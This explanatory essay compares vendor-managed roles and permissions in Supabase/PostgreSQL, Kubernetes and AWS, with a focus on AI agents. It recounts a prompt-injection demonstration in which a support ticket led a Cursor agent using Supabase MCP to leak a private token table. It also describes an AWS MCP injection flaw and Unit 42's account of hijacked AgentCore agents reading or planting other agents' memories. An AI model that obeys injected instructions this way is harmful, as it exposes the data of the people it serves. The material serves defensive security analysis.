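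Supabase protects certain roles with supautils, an extension that uses PostgreSQL's hooks, which let added code inspect a command before the server runs it. Supabase's *Role Security* describes two lists in the server's configuration file. The first, reserved_roles, contains Supabase's own roles, such as supabase_storage_admin, which customers cannot alter or drop. The second, reserved_memberships, contains PostgreSQL's most dangerous roles, which customers cannot grant to anyone. One of these is pg_read_server_files, which gives access to files on the server. Customers can still create and change any role that is on neither list.

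If a new version of PostgreSQL introduced another dangerous role, customers could grant it until Supabase added it to the list of forbidden memberships. PostgreSQL 16 follows the principle of fail-safe defaults more closely, since a user can grant a role only after receiving the ADMIN OPTION on it. The extension should therefore matter less for this risk on version 16 and later, though it still has other uses.

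An event trigger is a function that PostgreSQL runs automatically whenever somebody changes the structure of a database. Normally only superusers can create one, but supautils also lets a privileged customer role do so. According to pgEdge's documentation for version 3.2.2 of the extension, a superuser runs only the event triggers it owns, and the customer role cannot alter or drop a superuser's trigger. The restriction stops a customer's function from running with the provider's authority, which is what went wrong on Cloud SQL.

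### A support ticket that instructed an agent

All these protections keep a customer from acting as the vendor. They did not help in a July 2025 demonstration in which an outsider used the customer's own agent. The agent, part of the code editor Cursor, reached a Supabase database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for how AI agents discover and call external tools. Supabase had written the MCP server, the program that offers the database's functions as tools.

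*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) summarises an attack imagined by researchers at General Analysis. A developer asks Cursor to list the latest support tickets, one of which contains instructions addressed to the agent. The agent follows them, reads a private table called integration_tokens, and writes the contents into the ticket, where the attacker can see them.

Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* describes the permissions of the people and programs involved. The attacker used the public support form, which ran under a role named anon and could only create the attacker's own ticket and messages. The human support worker's role could read and answer tickets but could not open sensitive tables, so the database would have rejected the request if the worker had followed the ticket's instructions. The ticket was dangerous only because the agent that read it connected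 as service_role, which had far more access than the support worker's role.

Row-level security did not protect the table because the agent used service_role, which bypasses it. Supabase's *Postgres Roles* describes service_role as a role for elevated access that Supabase's API uses for this purpose. Such a role can be reasonable for a server program that checks each user's rights itself, but the agent made no such check and chose its next step based on whatever text it had just read. If it had held only pg_read_all_data, any row-level rules on integration_tokens would have applied, and it could not have written to the ticket.

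Supabase disputed part of this account in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025). It denied that MCP bypasses row-level security, which it described as fully enforced, but added that an MCP server may run at a higher privilege, "as was this case". The two accounts are compatible because the database applied its rules correctly, and those rules exempted the agent's role. Supabase also said that no customer had reported a leak through MCP, so the demonstration is evidence of a design weakness, not of actual harm.

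Supabase's remedies were of two kinds. It tried to make the model less likely to obey the injected text, by wrapping query results in warnings and experimenting with models that detect dangerous content. It concluded that these measures reduced the risk without eliminating it, much as David C had argued they would. It also provided settings that restrict the agent whatever the model decides. In the version of July 2026, Supabase lists three of these, all of them optional:

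| Setting | What it does | If the customer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| read_only | Runs SQL as a read-only database user and disables the other tools that make changes | The agent can write data, change tables and deploy functions |
| project_ref | Restricts the agent to one project and removes the account tools | The agent can reach every project in the customer's organisation |
| features | Turns on only the groups of tools that the customer names | Every group is on except storage |

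Supabase recommends the first two settings and fills them in when a customer copies the server's address from the dashboard or documentation. The sample configuration in the project's README includes none of the settings, so a developer who copies it gets an agent that can write to every project. Supabase's stated reason for keeping storage off is to limit the number of tools, not to improve safety.

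Read-only mode would have prevented the last step of the demonstration, in which the agent wrote the stolen data into the ticket. The agent could still have read the private table, and with a second tool, such as one that sends email, it might still have passed the data on. Supabase describes prompt injection as the main concern even in read-only mode. Its first recommendation is to keep agents away from production data. It also advises developers to approve each tool call by hand, though it admits that they will tire of doing so.

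The read-only user is another role that the vendor defines. Glama's *Postgres MCP Server Review* identifies it as supabase_read_only_user. A customer chooses whether the agent uses this role but does not write its permissions, so the customer cannot use it to give the agent access to only the tickets.

The setting is also weak because it is part of the server's address, in a configuration file on the developer's side, while the login behind it may allow much more. In its documentation from May 2026, Supabase tells customers who register their own application for the MCP server to grant write access to every available scope, because the server does not yet support narrower ones. A coding agent that can edit its own configuration file might therefore be able to remove the limit. OpenSSH avoids this by keeping its table of requests where the child process cannot change it. A narrower login is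 technically possible. Snap's *Run a sql query as supabase_read_only_user*, from the reference for a platform built on Supabase, describes an experimental interface that runs queries as the same user and accepts a token with permission only to read the database.

Supabase can also change the tools. It tells users to expect breaking changes before version 1.0, but says these should not affect most users because language models adapt automatically to the tools available. An agent could therefore start using a new tool without the customer changing any code. A customer that lists its allowed tool groups in the features setting would block a new group, but not a new tool added to a group it already allows.

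Other vendors limit the agent through the customer's database permissions. According to Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*, the read-only query tool for Cloud SQL runs with the privileges of the logged-in database user. If the customer creates a user for the agent and grants it access to two tables, the tool gives the agent no access beyond those tables.

A flaw in Amazon's MCP server for PostgreSQL shows why this is safer than trusting the server to filter commands. AWS (2026) reported in a security bulletin that text planted by an outsider could lead the server to run a program on the database machine, even in its default read-only mode. On databases that customers managed themselves, this worked only if the agent's role was a superuser or held pg_execute_server_program. AWS fixed the flaw in version 1.1.7, but described a dedicated database role with only the necessary privileges as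 the strongest control, because the database then enforces the limit whatever SQL it receives. For the support agent, this would be a customer role that can read and update the tickets table. A query on integration_tokens would fail, even if text in a ticket had led the agent to send it.

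## Kubernetes: default roles that the software restores

Kubernetes is open-source software that runs programs across a group of machines, called a cluster, and restarts programs that fail. People and programs control a cluster by sending requests to its API server, which checks the sender's permissions before acting. Like PostgreSQL, Kubernetes comes with ready-made roles, but customers can edit them, and the API server later undoes some of the edits.

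### ClusterRoles and bindings

A ClusterRole is a role defined for the whole cluster. A binding assigns it to users, groups or service accounts (the identities that programs run under). Administrators usually divide a cluster into namespaces, often one per team. A RoleBinding grants the role's permissions in one namespace, while a ClusterRoleBinding grants them throughout the cluster. An administrator can therefore define a role once and assign it separately in each team's namespace.

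According to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*, roles can only add permissions, and no rule can deny an action. If a default role is too broad for an agent, the customer can't use another role to restrict it. The customer has to edit the default role or assign the agent a narrower one.

Nobody can switch an existing binding to a different role; an administrator has to delete the binding and create a new one. One reason for this restriction is that an administrator can let a colleague manage a role's members without also letting them change which role those members get. The NIST study favoured this division of work. However, the binding fixes only the role's name, and the permissions under that name can still change.

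### The prefix and the label

Many default roles have names that start with "system:". This prefix means that the control plane, the set of programs that run the cluster, manages the role directly. For example, system:kube-scheduler is the role for the program that assigns workloads to machines. The Kubernetes developers warn that editing roles with this prefix can stop a cluster from working.

The four default roles meant for people do not have the "system:" prefix, so an auditor who searched for it would miss them. The cluster-admin role allows everything, and administrators normally assign the other three, admin, edit and view, within a namespace. Searching for the label kubernetes.io/bootstrapping=rbac-defaults is reliable because Kubernetes puts it on every default ClusterRole and every default binding.

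Kubernetes also reserves the prefix in the names of users and groups, but administrators must make sure that none of their own names start with it. User and group names come from whatever login system the customer connects to the cluster. The default bindings give cluster-admin to the group system:masters, so if a company's login system let employees name their own groups, an employee could become a superuser by choosing that name. PostgreSQL avoids this kind of mistake by rejecting reserved names.

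### What happens at each start

Every time the API server starts, it checks the default roles and bindings against the defaults for its own version and adds any missing permissions to the roles and any missing subjects to the bindings. Subjects are the users, groups or service accounts that a binding gives a role to. Kubernetes calls this process auto-reconciliation. It repairs accidental damage and brings the roles up to date after an upgrade.

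Customers can exempt a role or binding by setting its autoupdate annotation, a note attached to the object, to false. For a default role with a fixed list of permissions, the results are as follows:

| Event | Auto-reconciliation on | autoupdate set to false |
|---|---|---|
| The customer deletes a default permission | It returns at the next start | It stays deleted |
| The customer adds a permission | It stays | It stays |
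| A new version adds a permission | The role gains it when the upgraded server starts | The role does not gain it |
| A new version drops a permission | The role keeps it | The role keeps it |

The server only adds missing permissions to default roles, and clusters upgraded to version 1.22 kept a permission that was no longer among the defaults. The documentation's note that the server will overwrite administrators' edits to one default role, system:discovery, therefore only seems to contradict the second row.

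The server adds permissions to a default role but never removes them, so the role can only grow unless somebody intervenes. Android's history suggested the opposite rule, that a vendor's additions should wait for approval and its removals should take effect at once. A Kubernetes default role combines two of the four choices open to a customer. It gains the permissions the vendor adds, as an adopted role does, and keeps those the vendor removes, as a copied role does.

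A deleted permission stays deleted until the server restarts, which may be weeks later, so a test right after the edit would not reveal that the permission will return. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* advises administrators to remove bindings for the group system:unauthenticated where possible, because the group covers anyone who can reach the API server over the network. One default binding gives this group a role called system:public-info-viewer. If an administrator removes the group from that binding but leaves autoupdate on, the server will put it back when it next restarts.

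Setting autoupdate to false makes the deletion permanent and lets the customer refuse future additions. But a later version of Kubernetes may need a permission the role lacks, and part of the cluster may stop working. The customer then has to read each version's release notes and add missing permissions by hand. The setting applies to one role or binding at a time, so customers can limit this work to the few they have deliberately narrowed.

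Kubernetes' developers have taken care to preserve customers' choices when they add a role. Before version 1.14, anyone who could reach a cluster's API server could, by default, list the cluster's resource types, including those the customer had added, without logging in. *Harden Default RBAC Discovery ClusterRole(Binding)s*, a 2019 proposal, ended this for new clusters. The developers kept a few harmless items, such as the version number, open to everyone by moving them into a new role, system:public-info-viewer.

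If a cluster's administrator had already blocked anonymous users, the new role would have restored their access. The developers therefore made the upgraded server copy the old binding's subjects and autoupdate setting to the new binding. Clusters that had allowed anonymous access also kept it after the upgrade.

### Extending a vendor role with a label

Customers often add their own object types, called custom resources, to Kubernetes. The default roles cannot include permissions for these types because the Kubernetes developers do not know about them. *Cluster Role Aggregation*, the original Kubernetes design proposal, describes the two remedies available at the time. Customers could write a separate role, bind it in every namespace, teach everyone to assign it to new administrators, and clean up the bindings later. Or they could edit the default role directly and try to undo the edit safely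 later.

Aggregation replaced both. An aggregated ClusterRole contains a rule that selects other ClusterRoles by label. The aggregation controller, a program in the control plane, watches for ClusterRoles with a matching label and combines their permissions in the aggregated role. The default admin, edit and view roles work this way. If an administrator edits the view role's permissions directly, the controller overwrites the change, so any addition has to go in a separate, labelled role.

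Suppose a company runs its support agent on Kubernetes, and the agent's tool server records each call as a custom resource named ToolCall, with the arguments and the result. The company wants to let its staff read these records. An administrator creates a ClusterRole called toolcalls-view that permits reading and listing ToolCalls, and gives it the label rbac.authorization.k8s.io/aggregate-to-view with the value "true". The controller adds the permissions to view, and everyone who holds view in a namespace can then read the ToolCalls there. If the administrator deletes toolcalls-view, those users lose that access, and no binding changes in either case.

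The company has extended the vendor's view role while keeping the two owners' permissions separate. The Kubernetes developers maintain the default components, the company maintains toolcalls-view, and an auditor can see which of them supplied a permission. But the extension also lets everyone who holds the view role, including people in other teams' namespaces, read the ToolCalls in their namespace. Kubernetes deliberately excludes Secrets, the objects that store passwords and tokens, from the view role because a reader could use a service account's credentials to act as that account. If one of the agent's tools returned an access token and the server recorded it in a ToolCall, everyone with the view role in that namespace could read the token.

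Many add-ons install their own ClusterRoles, so the add-on's developers, rather than the customer's administrator, may choose the labels that add permissions to the default roles. Red Hat's bug report *Unprivileged users are being granted administrative control over ImageUpdater* describes an example in version 1.19 of OpenShift GitOps, an add-on for Red Hat's edition of Kubernetes. The add-on installed a role with a label that added its permissions to edit, so ordinary users with edit in a namespace could create, change and delete ImageUpdaters. The report warns that they might use these to deploy unauthorised software, but does not mention anybody misusing the access.

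The customer had assigned edit before the add-on extended it, and the add-on's author used aggregation as intended. The proposal includes an example of an add-on that extends the admin role when a customer installs it. It also suggests that only users with every permission on every resource should be able to turn a role into an aggregated one. Adding to an existing aggregated role requires far fewer permissions. Customers should therefore review the labels on an add-on's roles before installing it, as they would review a request to assign those permissions to everyone who holds view or edit.

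Vendors have their own reasons to prefer aggregation. In a plan for another role in the same product, Red Hat noted that its add-on reverted any change customers made to the existing, hard-coded role. With an aggregated role, customers could add permissions without writing a new role, and Red Hat could take most permissions from the default admin role instead of maintaining its own list. Any permission added to admin, whether by the Kubernetes developers or another add-on, would then be added to Red Hat's role too.

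### Granting only what you hold

Kubernetes lets a user create or change a role only if the user already holds every permission in it at the same scope, which for a ClusterRole means across the whole cluster. A user can create or change a binding only if they hold every permission in the role it assigns. So a user who cannot list Secrets across the cluster cannot write a ClusterRole that allows it or bind an existing one that does. The administrator who created toolcalls-view must have been able to read ToolCalls in every namespace.

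An agent that manages a cluster could therefore be allowed to write roles without being able to give itself new permissions by doing so. PostgreSQL's ADMIN OPTION rule has a similar purpose.

The "escalate" and "bind" permissions are exceptions. "Escalate" lets a user put permissions they lack into a role, and "bind" lets them assign a role whose permissions they lack. An administrator can limit "bind" to named roles. In the documentation's example, the user can grant others only the admin, edit and view ClusterRoles, within one namespace. This is safer than unlimited "bind", but all three are vendor roles, so the user can also grant any permissions that Kubernetes or an add-on later adds to them.

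The aggregation controller's default role includes "escalate" because the controller needs it to write permissions into roles without holding them all itself. Google Cloud raises a security alert if someone assigns this role across a whole cluster. Without the check on whoever creates a labelled role, a user could use the controller to add permissions they don't hold to the "view" role.

The check covers only permissions to write roles and bindings, but users can gain permissions in other ways. For example, a user with the edit role can run a program under any service account in the namespace and use that account's permissions. An agent with edit might not be allowed to read roles or bindings, yet could use a service account that can change them. To find out what the agent could do, an auditor has to add the permissions of every service account in the namespace to those listed in edit.

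Customer roles can also gain permissions without anyone editing them. Kubernetes lets a role use an asterisk to mean every resource or every action, including resource types that do not exist yet. If a company writes its own role to avoid the vendor's additions but uses asterisks in it, installing an add-on can still expand what the role allows.

### A permission removed only from new clusters

In July 2021, Cullen (2021), in *[kubernetes] CVE-2021-25740*, announced a flaw that affected every version of Kubernetes. The flaw concerned Endpoints, the objects that list the network addresses behind a service. Kubernetes normally maintains these lists, but anyone with the edit or admin role in a namespace could also write to them.

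The danger arises when several teams or customers (tenants) share a cluster and a load balancer, the program that forwards incoming traffic. The load balancer has to reach every tenant's programs, so each tenant's network rules allow traffic from it. If one tenant writes another tenant's address into its own list, the load balancer acts as a confused deputy and forwards traffic to that address, even if network rules block direct traffic between the two tenants.

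Cullen described the vulnerability as a low-severity design flaw with no patch. The main remedy was to remove write access to Endpoints from the edit and admin roles in clusters created with version 1.22 or later. Clusters created earlier keep that access when they upgrade. According to the documentation, the change also covered EndpointSlices, a newer format for the same lists. But according to a sample role on the same page, edit and admin never included EndpointSlices, so the change apparently affected only Endpoints.

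The administrator of an older cluster has to remove the permission by hand from system:aggregate-to-edit, the default role that supplies it to both edit and admin. Cullen advised administrators to then set autoupdate to false on that role so that the server would not restore the permission. He acknowledged that the role would miss new default permissions, though it had gained none since version 1.14. He recommended turning updates back on once there was a fix. The server's defaults no longer include the permission in version 1.22 or later, so turning updates back on there should not restore it. An administrator who forgets to do so will keep missing new default permissions for no benefit.

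The flaw remains unpatched. Datadog Security Labs' *Unpatchable Vulnerabilities of Kubernetes* (2026) lists it among four such flaws, but notes that each matters only in certain kinds of cluster. Two projects that let customers check a cluster against their own rules have published rules for this flaw. Kyverno's *Restrict Edit for Endpoints CVE-2021-25740* checks for the leftover permission, and Open Policy Agent's *Block Endpoint Edit Default Role* forbids the default role from granting it. Each rule is narrower than a cap because it covers one permission in one vendor role and would not stop an agent from getting the same permission through another role.

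Sparing old clusters was reasonable for a flaw of this severity. Some applications maintain their own Endpoints and would have failed on upgrade, as some Oracle customers' applications did after Oracle cut the CONNECT role's privileges. Cullen suggested writing a separate role for those applications. For new clusters, the documentation provides a labelled role that restores the old access, so customers who need it grant it visibly.

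Customers with older clusters shared by several tenants remained exposed unless they read the announcement and acted on it. Two clusters running the same version of Kubernetes can now have different permissions in the `edit` role, depending on when they were created.

Removing the permission everywhere would have been difficult because Kubernetes does not record who put a permission in a default role. If the server deleted everything absent from the new defaults, it would also delete permissions that customers had added. Aggregation lets customers keep their additions in their own labelled roles. If they all did so, the server could replace the vendor's components completely at each upgrade, and a withdrawn permission would disappear from old clusters as well as new ones.

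## Amazon Web Services: managed policies and generated agent roles

AWS avoids Kubernetes' difficulty in withdrawing permissions because customers cannot edit the policies it manages. It can add or remove a permission in every customer's account without changing anything the customers wrote. In December 2021, it did both within nine hours.

In AWS's permission system, Identity and Access Management (IAM), a role is a principal that a person, program or service can take on temporarily. A separate document, called a policy, defines the permissions. An AWS policy therefore corresponds to a role definition, and attaching it to a principal corresponds to a role assignment.

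### Managed policies and service-linked roles

An AWS managed policy serves as a vendor role. AWS writes it, and customers can attach it to their users, groups and IAM roles but cannot change it. AWS warns that any update affects every principal with the policy attached. It says updates are most likely when it launches a service or adds operations to an existing one.

A customer managed policy is one that the customer writes and edits. AWS recommends these policies where its own grant more permissions than a task needs. It also acknowledges that writing them takes time and expertise, and it offers AWS managed policies to customers who want to start quickly.

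A service-linked role is an identity that AWS creates for one of its services. AWS attaches its own policy to the role and lets only that service use it. Customers cannot edit the role's permissions. They also cannot create an ordinary role whose name begins with "AWSServiceRoleFor", as the cloud security company Plerion (2025) pointed out. PostgreSQL reserves its "pg_" prefix in the same way. Plerion objected to service-linked roles as a whole because Amazon alone decides what access it needs inside a customer's account. It asked why AWS did not instead rely on roles that customers create and own, often from an AWS template.

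### Caps that stop short of AWS's own roles

AWS customers can cap permissions in two main ways. A permissions boundary limits a single user or role, while a service control policy limits whole accounts, which large customers manage together through AWS Organizations. With a few exceptions, service control policies apply to all users and roles in those accounts, including the root user, which is each account's most powerful login.

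Service-linked roles are one of the exceptions. According to AWS, service control policies do not affect them. A permissions boundary would probably not help either, because the customer would have to attach it to the role, and the only edit AWS describes for its support team's service-linked role is changing its description.

A newer cap, the resource control policy, limits access to a resource regardless of who requests it. AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* record that in November 2026 AWS extended these policies to AgentCore, its platform for building and running agents. An organisation can now set one limit on access to all its AgentCore resources, including for requests from outside the organisation. An answer in AWS re:Post's *do any permission policy types apply to service linked roles* confirms that service-linked roles are also exempt from this cap.

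| | Who writes and changes the permissions | Who assigns them | Do service control policies apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS managed policy | AWS | The customer | Yes |
| Customer managed policy | The customer | The customer | Yes |
| Service-linked role | AWS | AWS | No |
| Generated role | AWS's setup tool at first, then the customer | The setup tool, at the customer's request | Yes |

The customer's permission caps apply to every principal except those that AWS controls completely. These are exempt because a badly written cap could stop an AWS service from working, but the exemption leaves the customer dependent on AWS to set the permissions of its service-linked roles correctly.

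### The support policy of December 2021

AWS's support staff and automated systems investigate customers' problems through a service-linked role called AWSServiceRoleForSupport, which AWS creates with every new account. The role gets its permissions from AWSSupportServiceRolePolicy, a policy AWS designed to give access to metadata, such as the names and settings of resources, but not to customers' data.

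From 23:48 UTC on 21 December 2021 until 08:23 UTC the next day, the policy also included S3:GetObject, the permission to read files in AWS's storage service, S3. AWS called the addition inadvertent and reversed it. AWS said the permission was not used and could not have been, because only a tightly controlled set of support systems could take on the role, and those systems had no means of reading S3 files even with the permission. It also promised further safeguards to keep the policy from granting access to data again.

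AWS's explanation describes a two-key mechanism of the kind Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, except that AWS held both keys. Customers could partly check the claim. AWS pointed them to S3's access logs and to the data events in CloudTrail, which records account activity. The security company Check Point's *Leave It to The Machine* gave customers of its own product a query for finding such reads. But JupiterOne's *Understanding Suspicious Updates to AWS Managed Policies* directed its advice to customers who had data events turned on. Customers without any of these logs had to rely on AWS's explanation.

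JupiterOne, which sells a tool that detects such changes, argued that the role itself was the core problem. AWS creates the role automatically, customers cannot remove it, and its permissions apply to every resource of a given type. In JupiterOne's account, the added permission covered any unencrypted file in any bucket (an S3 container for files). Tenable's *keep your s3 safe from cloudtrail auditors* called the case extreme because no administrator had to attach the policy to anything, though it credited AWS with reversing the change quickly. Corey Quinn complained in Last Week in AWS's *Self-Disclosure Heals Many Wounds* that this was far from the first time an unreviewed change had reached a managed policy.

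These criticisms stand even if AWS was right that nobody could have read a file. The customers had not approved the permission and could not have blocked it. Their protection depended on the design of AWS's support systems, which they could not inspect.

The critics' objection that customers cannot delete the support role is now weaker. Customers still cannot delete it themselves, but they can ask their account manager to have it deleted, though only if they use AWS Organizations and pay for an Enterprise Support plan. AWS's engineers can do less to help customers who have the role deleted.

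The policy has grown quickly. AWS's *Amazon managed policies for Amazon Web Services Support* lists seven updates between 17 June 2025 and 22 June 2026, which together added 1,020 permissions. The largest update added 257 and the latest added 217. A later edition of the list includes another update, which added 152. From February 2022 to June 2026, the updates for which AWS gave a number added 2,523 permissions. Over the same period, the list records one removal, which covered permissions for services that AWS had shut down, such as WorkLink.

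These numbers show how little a customer could realistically review. They are not evidence that the support role can read more data, since AWS launches many services, each with its own metadata. AWS names the services in each update and gives a reason, but the reasons hardly vary. In April 2026, for example, it added AgentCore permissions "To debug issues related to Amazon Bedrock Agent Core". The list of updates is probably incomplete too. It covers only "important" updates and has 25 entries for this policy in 52 months, although AWS says it updates the policy once a month.

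### How the AgentCore policy grew

BedrockAgentCoreFullAccess is the AWS managed policy for people who build agents on AgentCore. AWS created it on 16 July 2025, and AWS has published seven updates to it since, all of them additions:

| Date | What the update added |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Creating the service-linked role that connects agents to a customer's private network |
| 8 October 2025 | Creating the service-linked role that manages agents' identity tokens |
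| 9 October 2025 | The same entry again |
| 3 November 2025 | Creating and writing to certain storage buckets; listing buckets and reading files; listing container images; allowing the use of encryption keys; changing access rules for logs |
| 2 December 2025 | Listing container images (again); calling AI models to evaluate agents; creating and indexing logs of evaluations |
| 7 August 2026 | Creating the service-linked role for agents that run on dedicated machines |
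| 1 September 2026 | Allowing the use of encryption keys for the engines that check agents' tool calls |

Most of these followed a new feature, as AWS had told customers to expect. Four of the seven entries let a developer with this policy create a service-linked role, a principal in the account that is exempt from the organisation's service control policies. Because the developer is still subject to those policies, an organisation that does not want one of these roles can use them to stop its developers from creating it, but must do so before the role exists.

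According to AWS's reference page *BedrockAgentCoreFullAccess*, which prints the whole policy, AWS edited the policy on 12 February 2026, bringing it to version 15. The change log still had no entry for that date in October 2026, so an administrator who relied on the log would have missed the edit. The log lists only five earlier updates, although version 15 should mean 14 revisions since the first. Some versions may have been trivial, or AWS may have described several in one entry.

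Customers who know about it can fill the gap with an independent archive, zoph-io's *MAMIP*, which checks more than 1,465 AWS managed policies every four hours on weekdays, stores each new version and sends alerts. ReadOnlyAccess, the most frequently revised policy, has reached 97 versions. Alerts arrive only after a new version is in force, so they help customers react to a change but not refuse it.

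AWS's published summary of the policy also omits a broad permission to read S3 files. AWS describes this access as limited to buckets whose names begin with "bedrock-agentcore-gateway-" and to requests that come through AgentCore. Version 15 contained that rule and a second one that let the holder read files in every bucket in the account. In its log entry for November 2025, AWS mentions permission to read files but not that it covers every bucket. This is the same S3:GetObject permission that caused the alarm in 2021. Here it goes to the customer's own staff rather than to AWS, and an administrator had to attach the policy. But an administrator who attached it in July 2025 did so months before AWS announced the permission to read files. If the customer had also attached the policy to a support agent, a hostile ticket might have led the agent to read any file that its bucket's own rules and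 encryption did not protect.

Even a complete log would not show every permission the policy gains. Its first statement allows "bedrock-agentcore:*", which covers every AgentCore action, including any that AWS adds later. In October 2026 AWS introduced a permission for setting how long an agent's long-term memories last. Anyone with BedrockAgentCoreFullAccess could use it immediately, without a new version of the policy. Kubernetes administrators run the same risk when they use an asterisk in a role.

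### Tokens for a user whom nobody has checked

That asterisk covers GetWorkloadAccessTokenForUserId, among other actions. An agent on AgentCore uses a workload access token to identify itself and the user it is working for. The caller of this action supplies the user's identifier as plain text, and AgentCore issues the token without checking the identifier against the company's login system. Any program allowed to call the action can therefore obtain a token for any user it names. This resembles Hardy's compiler, which accepted any file name a user typed.

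AWS considers the action suitable for development. For production, it advises customers to write their own policies that allow only GetWorkloadAccessTokenForJWT. A JWT is a signed statement from a login system about who the user is, and AgentCore checks its signature, issuer and expiry date before issuing the access token. If an agent always has a JWT available, AWS recommends that the customer also explicitly deny the unchecked version, an option Kubernetes does not have.

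A customer who follows AWS's instructions could still end up granting the unchecked action. AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* repeats the advice to deny it in production, but the sample execution role on the same page grants it. An execution role is the IAM role that an agent runs under, so the agent itself would have the permission. The sample limits the permission to that one agent's identities, which reduces the harm, but the agent could still claim to be working for any of its users.

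AWS's own service has the permission more broadly. The service-linked role for identity tokens, introduced in October 2025, could at first issue all types of workload token, but only within the account's default directory of agent identities. In November 2026 AWS extended this to all resources and announced the change in its release notes. The service needs such permissions to issue tokens, but customers who had accepted the role with the original limit could not keep that limit, because neither service control policies nor resource control policies apply to the role.

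### The starter toolkit's generated roles

Customers control a generated role, unlike a service-linked role, but they also have to correct the vendor's mistakes in it. The AgentCore starter toolkit is a command-line tool that sets up everything an agent needs, including its memory store, container repository and execution role. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the roles the toolkit generated. According to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*, the researcher Ori Hadad published the results on 8 April 2026.

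Instead of giving an agent access to its own resources, the generated role used wildcards that covered the whole account:

| Resource | What the role allowed | What an attacker in control of the agent could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Reading and writing any agent's memory | Other users' conversations, or a way to plant false ones |
| Code interpreters | Starting and using any interpreter | The permissions of a more powerful interpreter |
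| Container images | Downloading any image in the account | Source code and configuration files |
| Runtimes | Invoking any other agent | The use of an agent with more access |

Even with the wildcard for memory, an attacker had to include the memory's identifier in each request, and that identifier ends in a string of random characters. Unit 42 downloaded an agent's container image, the package that holds its code and files, and found the agent's memory identifier in a configuration file. With that identifier and the wildcard in its role, a hijacked agent could read another agent's conversations or insert false ones, which the second agent might later act on.

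The role already authorised access to every memory, so knowing a memory's identifier was enough to reach it. The identifier therefore worked as a password, though nobody had designed it as one. If the role had covered only the agent's own memory, the leaked identifier would have been harmless.

A code interpreter can let an agent run code with permissions the agent doesn't have. The interpreter is an isolated environment with its own IAM role. If a support agent with few permissions sends code to an interpreter that the finance team set up, the code runs with the interpreter's permissions. This makes the interpreter a confused deputy. Any agent that accepts requests from another agent with less access can become one too. An auditor who looked only at the support agent's data permissions would miss both risks.

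An attacker has to take over one agent before doing any of this. Injected text in a ticket might be enough if the agent has a tool general enough to call AWS's services, but probably not if its only tools read and update tickets. Unit 42 demonstrated downloading the image and recovering the identifier. It inferred the risks involving interpreters and runtimes from the policy's text, and did not report an attack on a real customer. Palo Alto Networks sells products that look for agents with excessive permissions, but the central finding does not depend on the company's judgement because AWS agreed with the finding.

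Unit 42 reported the problem to AWS on 17 November 2025. AWS began investigating the next day, asked for more details on 14 December and replied with clarifications on 28 January 2026. It told Unit 42 that the generated roles do not follow least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". It also added a documentation warning that the roles are for development and testing.

A warning in the documentation is a weak control when the tool is meant to save developers from thinking about roles. A developer whose agent works in testing has little reason to replace its role before launch. AWS could have generated narrow permissions for at least the memory and the repository, since the toolkit creates both and has their names.

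The toolkit still generates an execution role if the developer does not supply one. The June 2026 edition of AWS's *Runtime Permissions* describes a role that can still download every container image in the account. The guide does not list the wildcards for memory, interpreters and runtimes, so AWS may have narrowed the template, or the documentation may be incomplete. The guide also includes a production example that limits an agent to its own repository.

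AWS now recommends a different tool, the AgentCore CLI, for new projects. AWS says that no single least-privilege policy suits every project the CLI can deploy, and it tells customers to use broad deployment permissions only for development and testing. The sample execution role in AWS's current instructions still grants access to every repository.

Customers can find their existing generated roles by name, since the toolkit begins each one with "AmazonBedrockAgentCoreSDKRuntime". BedrockAgentCoreFullAccess lets its holder assign an agent any existing role with "BedrockAgentCore" in its name, including these. In version 15, the policy allowed a developer to list container images but not download them. The developer could get around this restriction by launching an agent with one of the old generated roles.

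Developers who use the toolkit need still broader permissions. AWS tells customers to give them a policy that lets them create roles and set those roles' permissions, as long as each role's name contains "BedrockAgentCore". Because the policy does not require a new role to have a permissions boundary, a developer could give the role more permissions than their own and run an agent under it. Kubernetes blocks this by default, but on AWS the customer has to prevent it with a cap on permissions, such as a service control policy.

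### Limits the customer can set on an AgentCore agent

In March 2026 AWS released a feature designed to limit what agents can do. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a customer's security team can write rules about which tools an agent may use and with what inputs. The team can write them in ordinary English, which AgentCore converts into Cedar, AWS's language for access rules. The AgentCore Gateway, which sits between the agent and its tools, checks each request against these rules before allowing or denying it.

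Like the table of requests in OpenSSH, the rules are outside the program they restrict. A company could let its support agent update tickets but not export them, and a hostile ticket could not change that. But the gateway can only check requests that pass through it. An agent can bypass it by using its execution role to call an AWS service directly, as in Unit 42's demonstration, so the customer needs a narrow role as well as the rules.

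Since October 2026, AWS has also let customers restrict each session of an agent to its own data while all the sessions share one execution role. Without this restriction, an agent that serves a hundred users under a single role can reach all of their data in every session. The feature works only on the second version of the AgentCore runtime, and the customer has to write the restriction into the role's policy.

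AWS can change an agent's tools as well as its permissions. AgentCore's managed harness, which runs an agent without any code from the customer, comes with default tools. In November 2026 AWS upgraded these defaults, which now include tools for retrieving web pages, accessing files and delegating work to other agents. AWS warned that "managed defaults can evolve" and told customers who need a fixed set of capabilities to list the tools individually. If a customer accepts the defaults for both tools and permissions, AWS can supply a new tool and the permission it needs without the customer making a decision.

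### Whether a vendor should update permissions automatically

One argument for automatic updates is convenience. When AWS added a way to run agents on dedicated machines in August 2026, developers with BedrockAgentCoreFullAccess received permission to create the service-linked role the feature needs. Customers who had copied the policy would have had to find and add the missing permission themselves. Doing this across hundreds of AWS services would be a lot of work for a small company, and some would probably grant far too many permissions instead.

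Automatic updates also let AWS correct its own mistakes. AWS removed S3:GetObject from the support role in every account without customers having to act. It could not do the same for the starter toolkit's roles, because customers owned them, so it published a warning and left customers to fix the roles themselves. A customer who deployed an agent in 2025 and never read the documentation again would still have the original role.

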